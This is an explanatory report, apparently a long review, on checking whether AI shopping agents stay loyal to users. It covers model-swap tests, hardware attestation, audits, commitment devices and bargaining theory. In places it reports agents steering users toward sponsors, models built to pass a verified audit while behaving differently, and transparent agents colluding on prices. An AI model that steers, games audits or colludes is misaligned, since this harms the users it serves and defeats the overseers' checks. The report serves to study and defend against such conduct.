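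An agent could get authorisation for one action and then perform another. For example, it could get a valid proof for the $425 order and then send the $450 one. To prevent this, the shop or payment service would have to compare the proof with the order it receives and refuse the payment if they differ.

### Testing for a swapped model

Some tests need no cooperation from the provider because they look for signs in the replies that another model wrote them. A provider that wants to save money may use a cheaper model for only some requests, which is harder to detect than a complete replacement. Honest providers also use different settings, which change the text even when the model is the advertised one.

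In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies describe a test for this situation. The auditor runs their own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it:

z = (observed surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token, summed over the reply. The auditor first adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the output is, so that the scores centre on zero. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings, which shift all the replies together. Replies from a substitute model tend to stand out individually, so the auditor counts the replies with *z* above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce.

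An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. The researchers simulated audits in which a substitute answered one request in ten. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings, the test detected the swap at least 69 per cent of the time. For each of 26 honest services, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9 per cent of audits.

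In one exception, the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model, served from its developer's own platform with default settings. The test never detected the substitute when it answered one in ten requests, even with 400 requests. A result that shows no substitution is therefore weak evidence against a swap between closely related models.

Exam-style benchmarks are often less useful for this purpose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that compressed versions of a model score almost the same as the original. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider may also recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the real model. An audit should therefore use requests that look like ordinary ones.

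Auditors can also replay a recorded request on the declared model and compare the results. Zhou derives the same bound as for runs without steering, so a deviation of up to about 3 per cent is still possible after 100 successful replays. Replay works better with some models than others, as Zhou found a 5.8-fold difference among nine models in how consistently they reproduced their own output.

*API-TAIL* requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it to check a service that claims to run GPT or Claude. The auditor must also see the model's replies unaltered, but a shopping agent may return only a basket or a receipt. The method is probably most useful to an operator that rents a model with public weights and wants to check that the supplier is running it.

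### Whom the user still has to trust

Attestation moves trust from the operator to other parties, including the chip maker, because the signature depends on the chip maker's keys and built-in software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's system for cloud servers, lists AMD among the things a user must trust. In a system like Omega, the user must also trust NVIDIA. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon is both the cloud provider and the party that vouches for the measurement.

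The user also depends on whoever houses the machine. AMD's system is designed to protect against a cloud company's software and its employees with remote access, but it assumes that the host will not physically attack the running chip. The cloud company is usually the host too, so the user still has to trust it not to make such an attack. If the operator keeps the server on its own premises, the user has to trust the company that the attestation was meant to check.

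Researchers have published physical attacks on this kind of hardware, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites some of them. It proposes a way to confirm which data centre a machine is in, so that users can at least insist on one run by a company they trust. AMD's security model relies on the host's good conduct to prevent invasive physical attacks. Bodea and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from what Omega defends against.

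Attacks can also work through software. AMD's earlier systems signed attestations with a fixed key. Because that design was weak, AMD introduced a key tied to the version of the chip's built-in software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that, on the first generation of server chips with this system, an attacker can extract the secret behind these keys using software alone. The attacker could then pass off an outdated machine as an updated one, so a careful user should refuse attestations from the affected chips.

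Even with perfect hardware, the check depends on where the expected value of *m* comes from. If the operator publishes it, a match shows only that the operator runs what it said it would run. To check more than that, the user, or someone the user trusts, has to build the program from its public code and compute the hash independently. The check can also depend on different companies, as Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, a guide for customers of its Model Vault service, shows. On AMD machines, a Cohere program on the customer's side evaluates the evidence, while on Intel machines an Intel service does so.

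A company could also give one user different information from everyone else. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes such a flaw, which the security firm Trail of Bits found in Meta's private AI service. A malicious server could have identified particular users by giving them their own encryption keys. Apple guards against this by publishing its keys in a public log, where everyone can see the same ones. A public log of expected program hashes would similarly make it hard to give one customer a different version of the program.

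Finally, somebody has to read the code, because, as *AMD SEV-SNP* states, attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". Few users can judge a program themselves, and Jin and colleagues expect most to rely on a wider community of researchers. Each update produces a new hash, so that community has to keep reviewing new versions. The program's loyalty is a separate question that depends on what the code and the model do.

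### Services that offer attestation

Some consumer services already use this technology, mainly to protect private conversations. Apple and Meta run private AI clouds with attestation. On 13 May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat with Meta AI for WhatsApp, which processes conversations in a TEE so that Meta cannot read them. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, call it a mass-market product. Confer, an assistant from the creator of the messaging app Signal, is more open. According to Goodin (2026), in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*, all of Confer's software, including its language models, is open source, and users can verify cryptographically that the service runs that software.

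TikTok has presented a related design for AI features that handle sensitive data. Sun and Guzzo (2026) call it Private Verifiable Compute in *Private AI*. Cohere offers attestation to customers who rent its models through Model Vault.

A privacy service needs to attest its software before the user sends anything. A shopping agent would also have to attest each result, because the user wants to know which program chose the laptop and whether the operator changed the list afterwards. Proof-of-Guardrail and Omega have the components for this, but both are research systems. In a consumer product, the company's own app would probably check the attestations, so an independent auditor should be able to repeat the check with other software.

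## What an attested objective proves and what it leaves open

An operator that can prove which program it runs may want to claim something stronger, namely that its agent has the user's interests as its objective. How far an attestation supports that claim depends on what "objective" means. It can mean a scoring rule in the code, such as "value minus price". It can mean a written instruction to a language model, such as "act only for the user". Or it can mean the dispositions that a model learned in training, which nobody wrote down. A hash establishes something different about each:

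| What "objective" refers to | What a hash establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A scoring rule in code | The exact rule, which anyone with the code can read | Whether the numbers that go into the rule are right |
| A written instruction | The exact words the model received | Whether the model follows them |
| Learned dispositions | That these are the same weights an auditor examined | What the weights lead the model to do |

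*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) distinguishes evidence about what an agent runs on from evidence about how it behaves and calls the gap between them an open research problem.

### A rule that gives commissions no weight

Suppose the agent ranks offers with the formula used earlier for the two laptops, now with an estimate of value added:

score = value − price + b × commission

Value is the agent's estimate, in dollars, of what the laptop is worth to the user, and b is the weight on the operator's commission, earlier called *w*. Both sellers offer the same laptop, so its value should be the same, say $500. The $425 offer then scores 75 and the $450 offer scores 50 + 30b, so the $450 offer still scores higher once b exceeds 25/30, or about 0.83.

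If the operator publishes the code with b set to zero and runs it in a TEE, the user's software can confirm that this program ranked the offers. Anyone who reads the code can see that the weight on a commission is zero, which paired tests could only estimate from many purchases. But the $450 laptop can still win with b at zero.

The $425 offer may never have reached the program. If a search tool leaves it out, the $450 laptop has the highest score on the list and the attestation is still valid. The operator can show that it did not drop the offer after the search by moving its own filtering into the attested program and logging a hash of each tool's raw reply. Ruling out an omission by the search provider would require the provider to attest its own software, or an auditor to repeat the search elsewhere soon afterwards.

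*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) deals with a similar problem for an agency that scores grant applications with AI. Its design records a hash of each application so that anyone can check whether the file the model scored matches the original in the agency's submission system. Sellers could sign their offers, which would expose an altered price. A missing offer is harder to detect than an altered one because nobody has a complete list of laptop offers, whereas the agency has a list of everyone who applied.

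The value estimates may also favour a seller. An agent can reasonably value the same laptop less if the shop delivers late or refuses returns. But if it adds $26 to the value of the $450 offer, that offer scores 76 and wins with b at zero. An operator could therefore remove the commission from the formula and bring it back as a bonus for "trusted sellers". If the attested code calculates the estimates, a reader can find such a bonus. If a language model produces them, someone has to test the model, for example by swapping only the sellers' names. A log of every offer's estimated value and price would also let the user see whether the winning offer won on value or on price.

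After the ranking, the operator's app could still move the $450 offer to the top or send the order to a different shop. A signed hash of the list exposes a reordering only if software outside the operator's control compares it with what the user sees, and it exposes a redirected order only if the payment service checks the order against the hash. The grant design also writes each signed result to an append-only log, where later changes and deletions can be detected.

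*KNOX* (2026) describes a system that attests every step of a run, including each model call and each decision. It signs the policy governing the run together with the request it came from, so nobody can substitute a more permissive policy later. For the laptop, a similar chain could link the user's mandate, the offers received, the scores and the final order.

Even a complete chain for one purchase proves nothing about purchases that lack one. An operator could run the attested program for users who ask for proof and a different program for everybody else. The user's software should therefore request a signed document for every purchase and reject any result that comes without one.

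An operator that wants to keep its ranking formula secret could instead prove in zero knowledge that b is zero. The proof would not show that the rule itself is right, and Gabbay adds that it would not rule out bugs in the compiler that translates the rule. If the operator's software records the $30 as "marketing support" and gives that its own term in the formula, the proof about b remains valid even though the seller's money still affects the ranking. People therefore have to review the rule as well as the proof.

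### An instruction to serve only the user

An agent built on a language model usually has no b to inspect. The operator writes an instruction such as "Act only for the user and ignore payments from sellers", and the model chooses what to do. The operator can attest both this text and the model's weights. The hashes identify the exact words and model, but whether the model follows the words has to be tested.

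The flight study described earlier shows why someone has to test this, since two of the models usually favoured the sponsor more when told to act only in the customer's interest. If those runs had taken place in a TEE, each would have produced a valid attestation containing the hash of an instruction to be loyal.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes checking each action against a set of conditions, but acknowledges that these checks do not verify whether the agent's declared intent matches what its principal wants. The $450 purchase is under the limit, so it would pass if it came from an approved seller.

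An operator might add a guardrail and prove that it ran. Jin and colleagues' warning that such a proof is not a proof of safety applies here too, because the TEE can sign a valid document whether the guardrail's verdict is right or wrong. Of their two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 missed almost half of the unsafe examples, and 41 per cent of those it flagged were safe. The other, a fact-checking tool called Loki, missed 19 per cent of the non-factual examples and wrongly flagged 39 per cent of the factual ones.

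Neither guardrail checks for steering, and a warm description of the $450 laptop may be both harmless and true. A guardrail for loyalty would need access to the offers the agent left out. Proof that it ran would mean little to a buyer until researchers had measured its error rate.

Jin and colleagues also warn that a guardrail could run and still fail to control the agent, because a flaw in the measured program might let the unmeasured agent execute commands that bypass the guardrail. They suggest limiting the unmeasured part to text prompts, with no executable code. In their chat version, the signed data omit the user's question, so the document shows that the guarded program produced an answer but not which question it was answering.

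### Tying a test result to the version in use

Users need to know whether a published test of a model's behaviour applies to the version they are using, but at present they usually cannot find out. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one evaluated. Seven of the nine also ran a comparable public chatbot, and none of those seven disclosed which dated model version it used. The study covers what companies disclose, so some may keep better records internally.

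A model's name is little help in identifying its version. DeepSeek made ten documented releases under the name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*). The model kept the same name throughout, so users could not tell which version they had.

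Ristea and Mavroudis also examined a code that OpenAI returned with each reply to identify the configuration behind it. Over two months they collected 69,600 of these codes from six model names, using the same prompt and settings throughout. Four of the names were dated versions that researchers treat as fixed, yet each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers, and a new one may reflect a server change that has no effect on the answers, so the code is a poor guide to whether an audit still applies.

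An attestation would replace such codes with a measurement that outsiders can check. The operator could still change the measured software, but outsiders could tell because the measurement would change too. But if configurations vary as much as OpenAI's codes suggest, a hash of everything would change so often that few people would pay attention to it. The auditor and the operator would have to agree on which parts could affect loyalty, such as the weights, system prompt, tools and ranking code, and measure only those.

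Testing from outside is a weaker substitute. *CertClaim* (2026) finds that existing tests of which model a service runs either wrongly flag honest providers after permitted changes or miss models derived from the advertised one. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine companies had contract terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly extend to it.

Identifying a version by its content is already practical. Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each version with a hash and keeps older versions available. Abraham and Bucknall cite this as evidence that other providers could do the same. But Replicate reports these hashes itself, so users would still need a signature from a trusted execution environment (TEE) to verify them.

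Attestation can also help prove that an operator's statement is false. If an operator promises that every recommendation comes from the version an auditor tested, a user who receives a signed document with a different measurement can take it to a regulator or a court, which can check it without the operator's help. If the operator claims that its agent found no cheaper laptop, a signed log that contains the $425 offer is evidence against that claim.

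### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that joins the test to the attestation. It is meant for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. The developer does not want to hand over its weights, and the auditor does not want to reveal test questions that the developer could use to cheat. Applied to a shopping agent, it would work as follows:

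1. The auditor sends encrypted test code and test purchases to a TEE, and the developer sends its encrypted model.
2. The TEE runs the test and produces a single result, such as how much more often the model picks a seller that pays.
3. The TEE signs hashes of the model, the test code and the test data together with the result, and publishes them in a public log.
4. When a user wants to shop, a TEE loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the one in the log.
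5. Each answer comes with a signed document that links the model, the request, the answer and the audit result.

The user can then confirm that the answer came from a model with a particular score on a particular test. The user can also keep the document and show it to a regulator if the answer suggests the audit missed something.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks, which covered exam questions, summaries and toxic content. None of the benchmarks tested loyalty, so the paired test in step 2 extends the researchers' work. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, so a 300-token answer would take almost three minutes. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as on the graphics processor. Much of the difference is because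 the enclave had no graphics processor, and the researchers think suitable chips could reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

To fit the model into the enclave's memory, they compressed it to 4 bits per weight. It answered 51.4 per cent of the exam questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model, which also ran with a different context size. Their design lets a developer submit the compressed version for audit and serve the full one to users, with a signed statement that the compressed version came from the full one. The statement doesn't show that the two behave alike. Their benchmarks give no evidence on whether compression changes how a model treats sponsors, so an auditor of a shopping agent should test the version that users get.

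The design also attests a model that receives the user's prompt directly, whereas a shopping agent adds a system prompt, tools and perhaps separate ranking code. The earlier coding-agent experiment showed how much such additions can change a model's choices, so the audit and the hash would both have to cover the whole agent.

A signed result is only as reliable as the test behind it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer who has seen the test data can build a model that passes a cryptographically verified audit but behaves very differently on new data. Auditors therefore need test cases that are independent of the model.

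### When an update changes the agent

Operators have good reasons to update their agents, but every update to an agent's weights changes their hash, and the old audit result no longer applies. The most cautious response is to repeat the audit for every new hash, which is realistic only if the tests are largely automated.

*PAL*M* (2026) could make the auditor's work easier by attesting operations such as fine-tuning and compression without revealing the data or the model. An operator could then prove that a new version came from the audited one through a particular round of training, and the auditor could focus on what that training changed. The new version would still need testing, because a short round of training can make the model favor a seller.

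Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for what should happen when an AI system changes. A large change in a model's abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require new documentation. A change to a component, such as the system prompt, the search system or the choice of which model handles a request, would require disclosure. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrative.

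If a shopping agent's ranking code or search tool changes, disclosing the change would not be enough. Either change can redirect purchases without altering the weights, so it should trigger a new round of paired tests. The audit result could also have an expiry date, as *Governing Actions, Not Agents* recommends for the evidence it uses. This would limit how long people could rely on the result after an unnoticed change.

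A hash of an agent's weights changes the first time they are updated, so it cannot serve as a lasting identity. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, instead hash the agent's mandate and the limits of its authority, and let its weights, memory and skills change. Only an update signed by the operator can widen those limits, and that update produces a new hash.

This works better for a spending limit than for a duty of loyalty. Both laptops cost less than $500, so an agent could learn to prefer the more expensive one without exceeding its authority. The approach also relies on the operator's signature, and the operator is the party the user wants to check.

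### When memory changes the agent

An agent's behaviour can change without any update. If the agent remembers past purchases, its model receives different information for each user, so two people using the same attested version can get different recommendations.

Suppose an agent once bought from the $450 seller because of a commission and stored the note "prefers this shop". The operator later sets b to zero, so that commissions no longer count, and attests the new program. If the note adds more than $25 to the estimated value of that seller's offers, the earlier commission will still lead the agent to choose the more expensive laptop, even though the attestation is accurate.

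*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that stored memories can become "silently authoritative" when an agent later treats a passing interaction as established knowledge. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that even harmless long-term memories changed how models interpreted a user's intent and made the models substantially less safe. Its tests used harmful requests in conversation, without shopping tools, so they do not show how strongly memory affects purchases.

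Schnabl and colleagues avoid the problem by starting each user session in a fresh enclave with empty memory and no permanent storage. That may be acceptable for a single laptop purchase, but many people want an assistant that remembers their clothing size or which airline they dislike.

If the agent keeps a memory, the auditor has to test it with one. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares the same model with and without memory to isolate the risk that memory adds. A loyalty auditor could run each paired test with an empty memory, then with an ordinary purchase history, and then with a history that includes sponsored purchases.

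No audit can cover every user's history, so users should be able to read and delete what the agent has stored about them. The signed record of a purchase could also include a hash of the memory the agent used. If the user kept a copy of that memory, an auditor could check it against the hash, then repeat the purchase with and without a disputed note. The hash itself would not show that the memory was fair.

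## Binding the agent and its operator in advance

Tests and attestations help users catch a disloyal agent, but an operator may still profit from steering users if auditors catch it only occasionally. Users therefore need a commitment device that binds the operator. A commitment device removes or penalises a later choice so that others can rely on a promise. If the agent negotiates for users, they may also want a device that binds the agent, because a seller will bargain differently with an agent that cannot give way.

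### What it takes to deter an operator

Let *g* be the operator's gain from steering one purchase, *d* the chance that someone detects and proves it, and *F* the amount the operator then has to pay. Steering earns the operator *g* − *dF* on average, so it stops being profitable when:

*d* × *F* ≥ *g*

In the laptop example, *g* is the $30 commission. How likely detection has to be depends on the penalty:

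| What the operator pays if someone proves the breach | Amount | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| The user's overcharge | $25 | None is high enough |
| The commission | $30 | 100% |
| Both | $55 | 55% |
| Ten times the commission | $300 | 10% |
| A hundred times the commission | $3,000 | 1% |

Compensating the user can never deter this operator, because it would still keep $5 even if users caught every breach. Disgorgement, a court order to hand over the profit from a breach, deters only if detection is certain. At any lower chance, the operator sometimes keeps the $30 and is otherwise no worse off than if it had not steered the user. If only one breach in 100 is detected, the penalty has to reach $3,000.

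A penalty that large for a $25 overcharge looks harsh, and innocent operators will also pay it if the test makes mistakes. If *e* is the chance of wrongly penalising an honest purchase, the condition becomes (*d* − *e*) × *F* ≥ *g*. With *d* at 1 per cent and *e* at 0.1 per cent, *F* rises to about $3,333, and an honest operator can expect to pay $3.33 per purchase in undeserved penalties, which it would probably pass on to its users.

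Raising the chance of detection is usually better than raising the penalty. An operator normally steers through a general rule in its software, so an auditor who proves the rule exists has evidence about every purchase it affected. If the operator steers 1 per cent of purchases, the earlier formula gives 300 test purchases a 95 per cent chance of including at least one steered purchase. If the auditor can recognise that purchase as steered, a penalty of about $32 is enough to deter steering, provided the operator pays it for every customer it steered and not only for the purchase the auditor caught.

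### Bonds, fees and limits

A small operator may not have the money to pay a large penalty. A bond deals with this by having the operator deposit money with a third party in advance and lose it if someone proves a breach. Other arrangements reduce the operator's gain or limit the user's loss:

| Arrangement | What it removes | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | The operator's ability to avoid paying a penalty | Steering that nobody can prove | Money tied up in the deposit |
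| Flat fee from the user, with no commissions | The gain from choosing one seller over another | Favouring the operator's own products, or searching carelessly | The fee |
| Full rebate of commissions to the user | The same gain | Payments under another name | The operator's income from sellers |
| Spending cap | Losses above the cap | Overcharging below it | Good purchases just over the cap |
| Required confirmation | Purchases the user has not seen | Offers the agent left out | The user's time |

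The size of a bond depends on how much the operator could earn before an audit catches it. Suppose the operator handles 10,000 laptop purchases a month and could earn $300,000 by steering them all. If a monthly audit has a 50 per cent chance of proving the steering, the bond must be at least $600,000. If tying up that money costs the operator 8 per cent a year, the bond adds 40 cents to the cost of each purchase.

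A flat fee is hard to introduce. A user who pays a $10 fee and gets the $425 laptop spends $435, which is $15 less than the steered purchase. But the operator gives up $30 from the second seller to earn that $10. No fee can make up the operator's loss on this purchase and still leave the user better off, because steering costs the user only $25. The operator would have to attract more customers by being loyal, which may not happen if users cannot tell loyal agents from others.

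A rebate can use the seller's money instead. If the operator returns $28 of the commission and keeps $2, the user pays a net $422 for the second laptop, and both user and operator are better off than with the first seller and no fee. But the $2 still gives the operator a reason to favour the second seller even if its price rises to $455 and the user pays a net $427. A partial rebate therefore reduces the operator's bias but doesn't remove it, as a full rebate would.

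Refusing commissions also makes the operator's promise easier to check. An accountant can look for payments from sellers in the operator's books, but checking a promise to ignore those payments requires the paired tests described earlier.

In the laptop case, a cap of $430 would block the steered purchase, but a user who knew enough to set it would hardly need the agent to find the price. Caps are most useful against large errors, and the payment service should enforce them so they hold even if the agent ignores its instructions.

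Confirmation helps only if the user can recognise a bad choice, which most participants in the e-book experiment could not. It may also make the agent less effective. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI advisers, coaches and delegates in negotiations between several parties, and suggests that full delegation may work better than keeping a person involved at each step. People may still prefer to keep control. Asking for confirmation only above a certain amount, or when the agent passes over the cheapest offer, would save much of the user's time.

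### Committing the agent against a seller

Suppose two parties can share $100 if they agree how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. Without commitments, they might settle on $50 each. If one sends an agent that verifiably cannot accept less than $70, the other takes $30 because the alternative is nothing. But if the agent's principal can secretly lower that minimum, the other party can hold out for $50 and expect the agent to give way. If both send agents with a fixed minimum of $70, there is no deal because the minimums add up to $140.

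Whether to commit therefore depends on *q*, the chance that the other side has done the same:

- committing earns 70 × (1 − *q*)
- staying flexible earns 50 × (1 − *q*) + 30 × *q*

Committing raises a party's expected payoff as long as *q* is below 0.4. If everyone has the same device and reasons this way, each side commits 40 per cent of the time, 16 per cent of the bargains fail and each party expects $42, compared with $50 if nobody could commit. A device that helps the first few users could therefore leave people worse off once it is common. The outcome is less severe if an agent can back down at a cost. In a model by Dutta (2024), the parties either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible ones and reach a deal after delay and costly concessions.

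The idea that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom comes from Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so a seller who sees the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. An agent can serve the same purpose if the other side can see that its instructions are hard to change.

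The tactic works only if the other side can see the commitment, believes it is irreversible and has not already made one of its own. Schelling noticed that the seller could undo the bet by paying the third party to release the buyer. An AI agent's limit has a similar weakness. An attestation may prove that this agent cannot pay more than $420, but the user could start another agent with a higher limit a minute later. The limit would be more credible if the user's payment service refused to raise it for a week, but the user would then lose the laptop if the seller could not go below $425.

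A bond also deters nothing if the operator can persuade its holder to return the money after a breach. The holder should therefore have a reputation for strictness that is worth more to it than any one operator's business.

Sellers often have an advantage here. Schelling observed that a party involved in many negotiations can refuse a concession on the grounds that it would have to make the same one to everybody else. A shop can use this argument against a person buying one laptop, who can't use it in return, though an operator that bargains for a million users might be able to.

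### Giving an agent a different goal

Commitment can even make it worthwhile to give an agent a goal that differs from its principal's. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, modelled two firms whose owners care only about profit but can reward their managers for sales as well:

manager's score = α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

Suppose the price of a product is $60 minus $1 for each unit the two firms make, and each unit costs $20 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm earns about $178. If only the first owner rewards sales, with α at 0.5, the first manager produces more. The second manager knows this and produces less, so the first firm earns $200 and the second $100. But the second owner has the same incentive to reward sales. When both do, α settles at 0.6 and each firm earns only $128. Buyers gain from the lower price. If the firms sell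 differentiated products and choose prices instead of quantities, the owners reward managers for keeping sales low, and prices rise.

The model assumes that each manager knows the other's contract, that owners seldom change these contracts and that pay depends on profit and sales in this simple way. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai later found, in *Observable Contracts*, that when everyone knows the contracts, every Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where neither side can do better without the other doing worse, can become the equilibrium. In the bargain over $100, any split that uses the whole sum is Pareto-optimal, so making the contracts public can help the parties reach a deal but doesn't determine who gets the larger share.

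An auditor who finds that an agent's objective differs from its user's should therefore check who gains from the difference before concluding that the agent is disloyal. For example, an agent might be told to walk away above $420, even though its user would pay $500, because the lower limit benefits the user.

### When the other side cannot see clearly

These results depend on the other side seeing the contract. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) found that a contract outsiders cannot observe does not commit the agent if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary incentive problems between principal and agent, and the two have the same preferences over income and effort. The intuition is that a seller cannot react to instructions it does not see, so the user gains nothing by making them tougher.

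Katz expected that these conditions would usually fail among people. When they fail, terms meant only to motivate an agent or share risk can also make the agent a tougher negotiator. This probably matters less for software, which earns no income and has no reason to avoid effort, but the operator's income could still affect bargaining. For example, sellers who know that an operator earns a fee only on completed purchases may guess that its agent will concede easily.

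Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight error in what the other side observes can remove the advantage of committing first. In the example of the two firms, if the first could commit directly to making 20 units and the second saw this perfectly, the second would make 10 and the first would earn $200. Now suppose the second firm relies on a report that is occasionally wrong. If it is convinced that the first always makes 20 units, it will dismiss any other figure as an error and still make 10. But then the first firm could make 15 and earn $225, so the second has no reason to expect 20. The only plans that neither firm would gain by changing are those they would choose without commitment, in which each makes about 13 units and earns $178.

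This argument assumes that each side follows a fixed plan. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that if the parties may choose at random between plans, there is always another equilibrium that comes close to full commitment when the error is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested the argument's prediction with people in four versions of such a game and found no support for it among experienced players. So a rare fault is unlikely to make an attestation worthless in bargaining.

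The cost of checking may be a bigger problem. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the first mover leaves both sides with the same payoffs as if observation were impossible. A party that already expects a certain commitment has no reason to pay to confirm it. Most of the cost of checking an attestation comes from reviewing the program. If reviewers did this once and published the result for all sellers, the cost per bargain would be close to zero.

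### Programs that inspect each other

Two agents with fixed demands can collide, but an agent whose commitment depends on the other's program can avoid this. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent can each be candid about needs and defects or withhold what they know. Using the standard payoffs, with the buyer's listed first, the results are:

| | Seller's agent is candid | Seller's agent withholds |
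|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent is candid | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer's agent withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other does, each agent scores higher by withholding. Both therefore get 1, although both could have had 3.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the game in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program before acting. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player can do better by replacing only their own. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with Tennenholtz's CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots are both candid and get 3 each. A player who switches to a program that withholds gets only 1, because the remaining CliqueBot withholds too.

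*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding even an irrelevant comment to one copy ends this cooperation. Other programs base their choice on the other program's behaviour instead of its text. Duclaux and colleagues describe DupocBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it and defects if it finds none. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, and two copies of it cooperate if the search may consider long enough proofs, even though they seem bound to wait for each other.

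Programs can also simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains a design in which a program cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. The small probability stops the two from simulating each other forever. With ε at 0.05, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. The design works even when the other program is hard to interpret. But with three parties, each simulation can start two more, and the number of simulations can grow out of control.

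All these designs assume that the program each side reads is the one that will act. A seller could send the code of a candid agent and run different code. Attestation could prevent this if each agent ran in a trusted execution environment and checked the other's measurement before the bargain began. CliqueBot's test would then be a comparison of two hashes. A list of hashes that independent reviewers had approved would be more practical, because it would let different programs cooperate. The measurements would have to cover the whole agent and, as Bodea and colleagues add, any other agents taking part.

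Language models fit this theory only loosely, because nobody can prove from a model's weights that the model will be candid, and its output depends on chance and the conversation as well as the program. Simulating a model requires no such proof, but a few candid test conversations do not guarantee that the next one will be candid.

One way round this is for the language model to write a short program that does the bargaining. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent when the researchers had scrambled all the names in the code. The models found programs with random elements harder to predict. Newer models may do better, but an error rate of one in eight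 is too high for a check on which money depends.

Agents then wrote programs for repeated games and could see their opponent's previous code. Those told to deceive wrote feints into their programs but did not score much better than their opponents. This suggests that open code limits deception, at least in simple games. But a program that bargains over a real contract would be longer, and it might call a language model for decisions that require judgment.

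Cooperation between agents may also hurt users. Duclaux and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma to model collusion, and in their experiments programs colluded more when they were more transparent to each other. Two shops whose agents could verify each other's pricing rules might find it easier to keep the price of a laptop at $450. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that credible commitments can enable extortion and prevent recourse. A seller's agent that provably could not grant refunds would have a strong bargaining position against a customer with a broken laptop.

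### When proof gives away the user's price

An agent that proves its objective to a seller may reveal what its user would pay. If the attested rule is "value minus price" and the file values the laptop at $500, a seller who reads it can raise the price from $425 to $499. The $420 limit discussed above avoids this problem because it is a bargaining position below the user's true value. Users who want to display a limit should therefore choose one they would be happy to pay and keep the true value private. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), counterparties respond to disclosures by fixed rules, so researchers can measure what a disclosure costs by running the same negotiation with and without it.

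Hiding a buyer's budget may not be enough to protect it. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a buyer's agent discuss wireless headphones with a seller's agent for up to four turns. They assigned each buyer one of six target values from $50 to $500. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent received a description of a consumer, such as a graduate student or a serious audiophile, with no dollar amount. In the other half, it received a budget in dollars and an order to keep it secret. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

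The slope in the table is the number of dollars the estimate rises for each extra dollar of the target. The second and third rows come from further checks.

| Condition | Average estimate for the $50 buyer | Average estimate for the $500 buyer | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the buyer | $88 | $510 | 1.00 |
| Description without words about money | $142 | $520 | 0.85 |
| Original description, with personal details removed from the conversation afterwards | $91 | $486 | 0.93 |
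| Secret budget in dollars | $111 | $222 | 0.21 |

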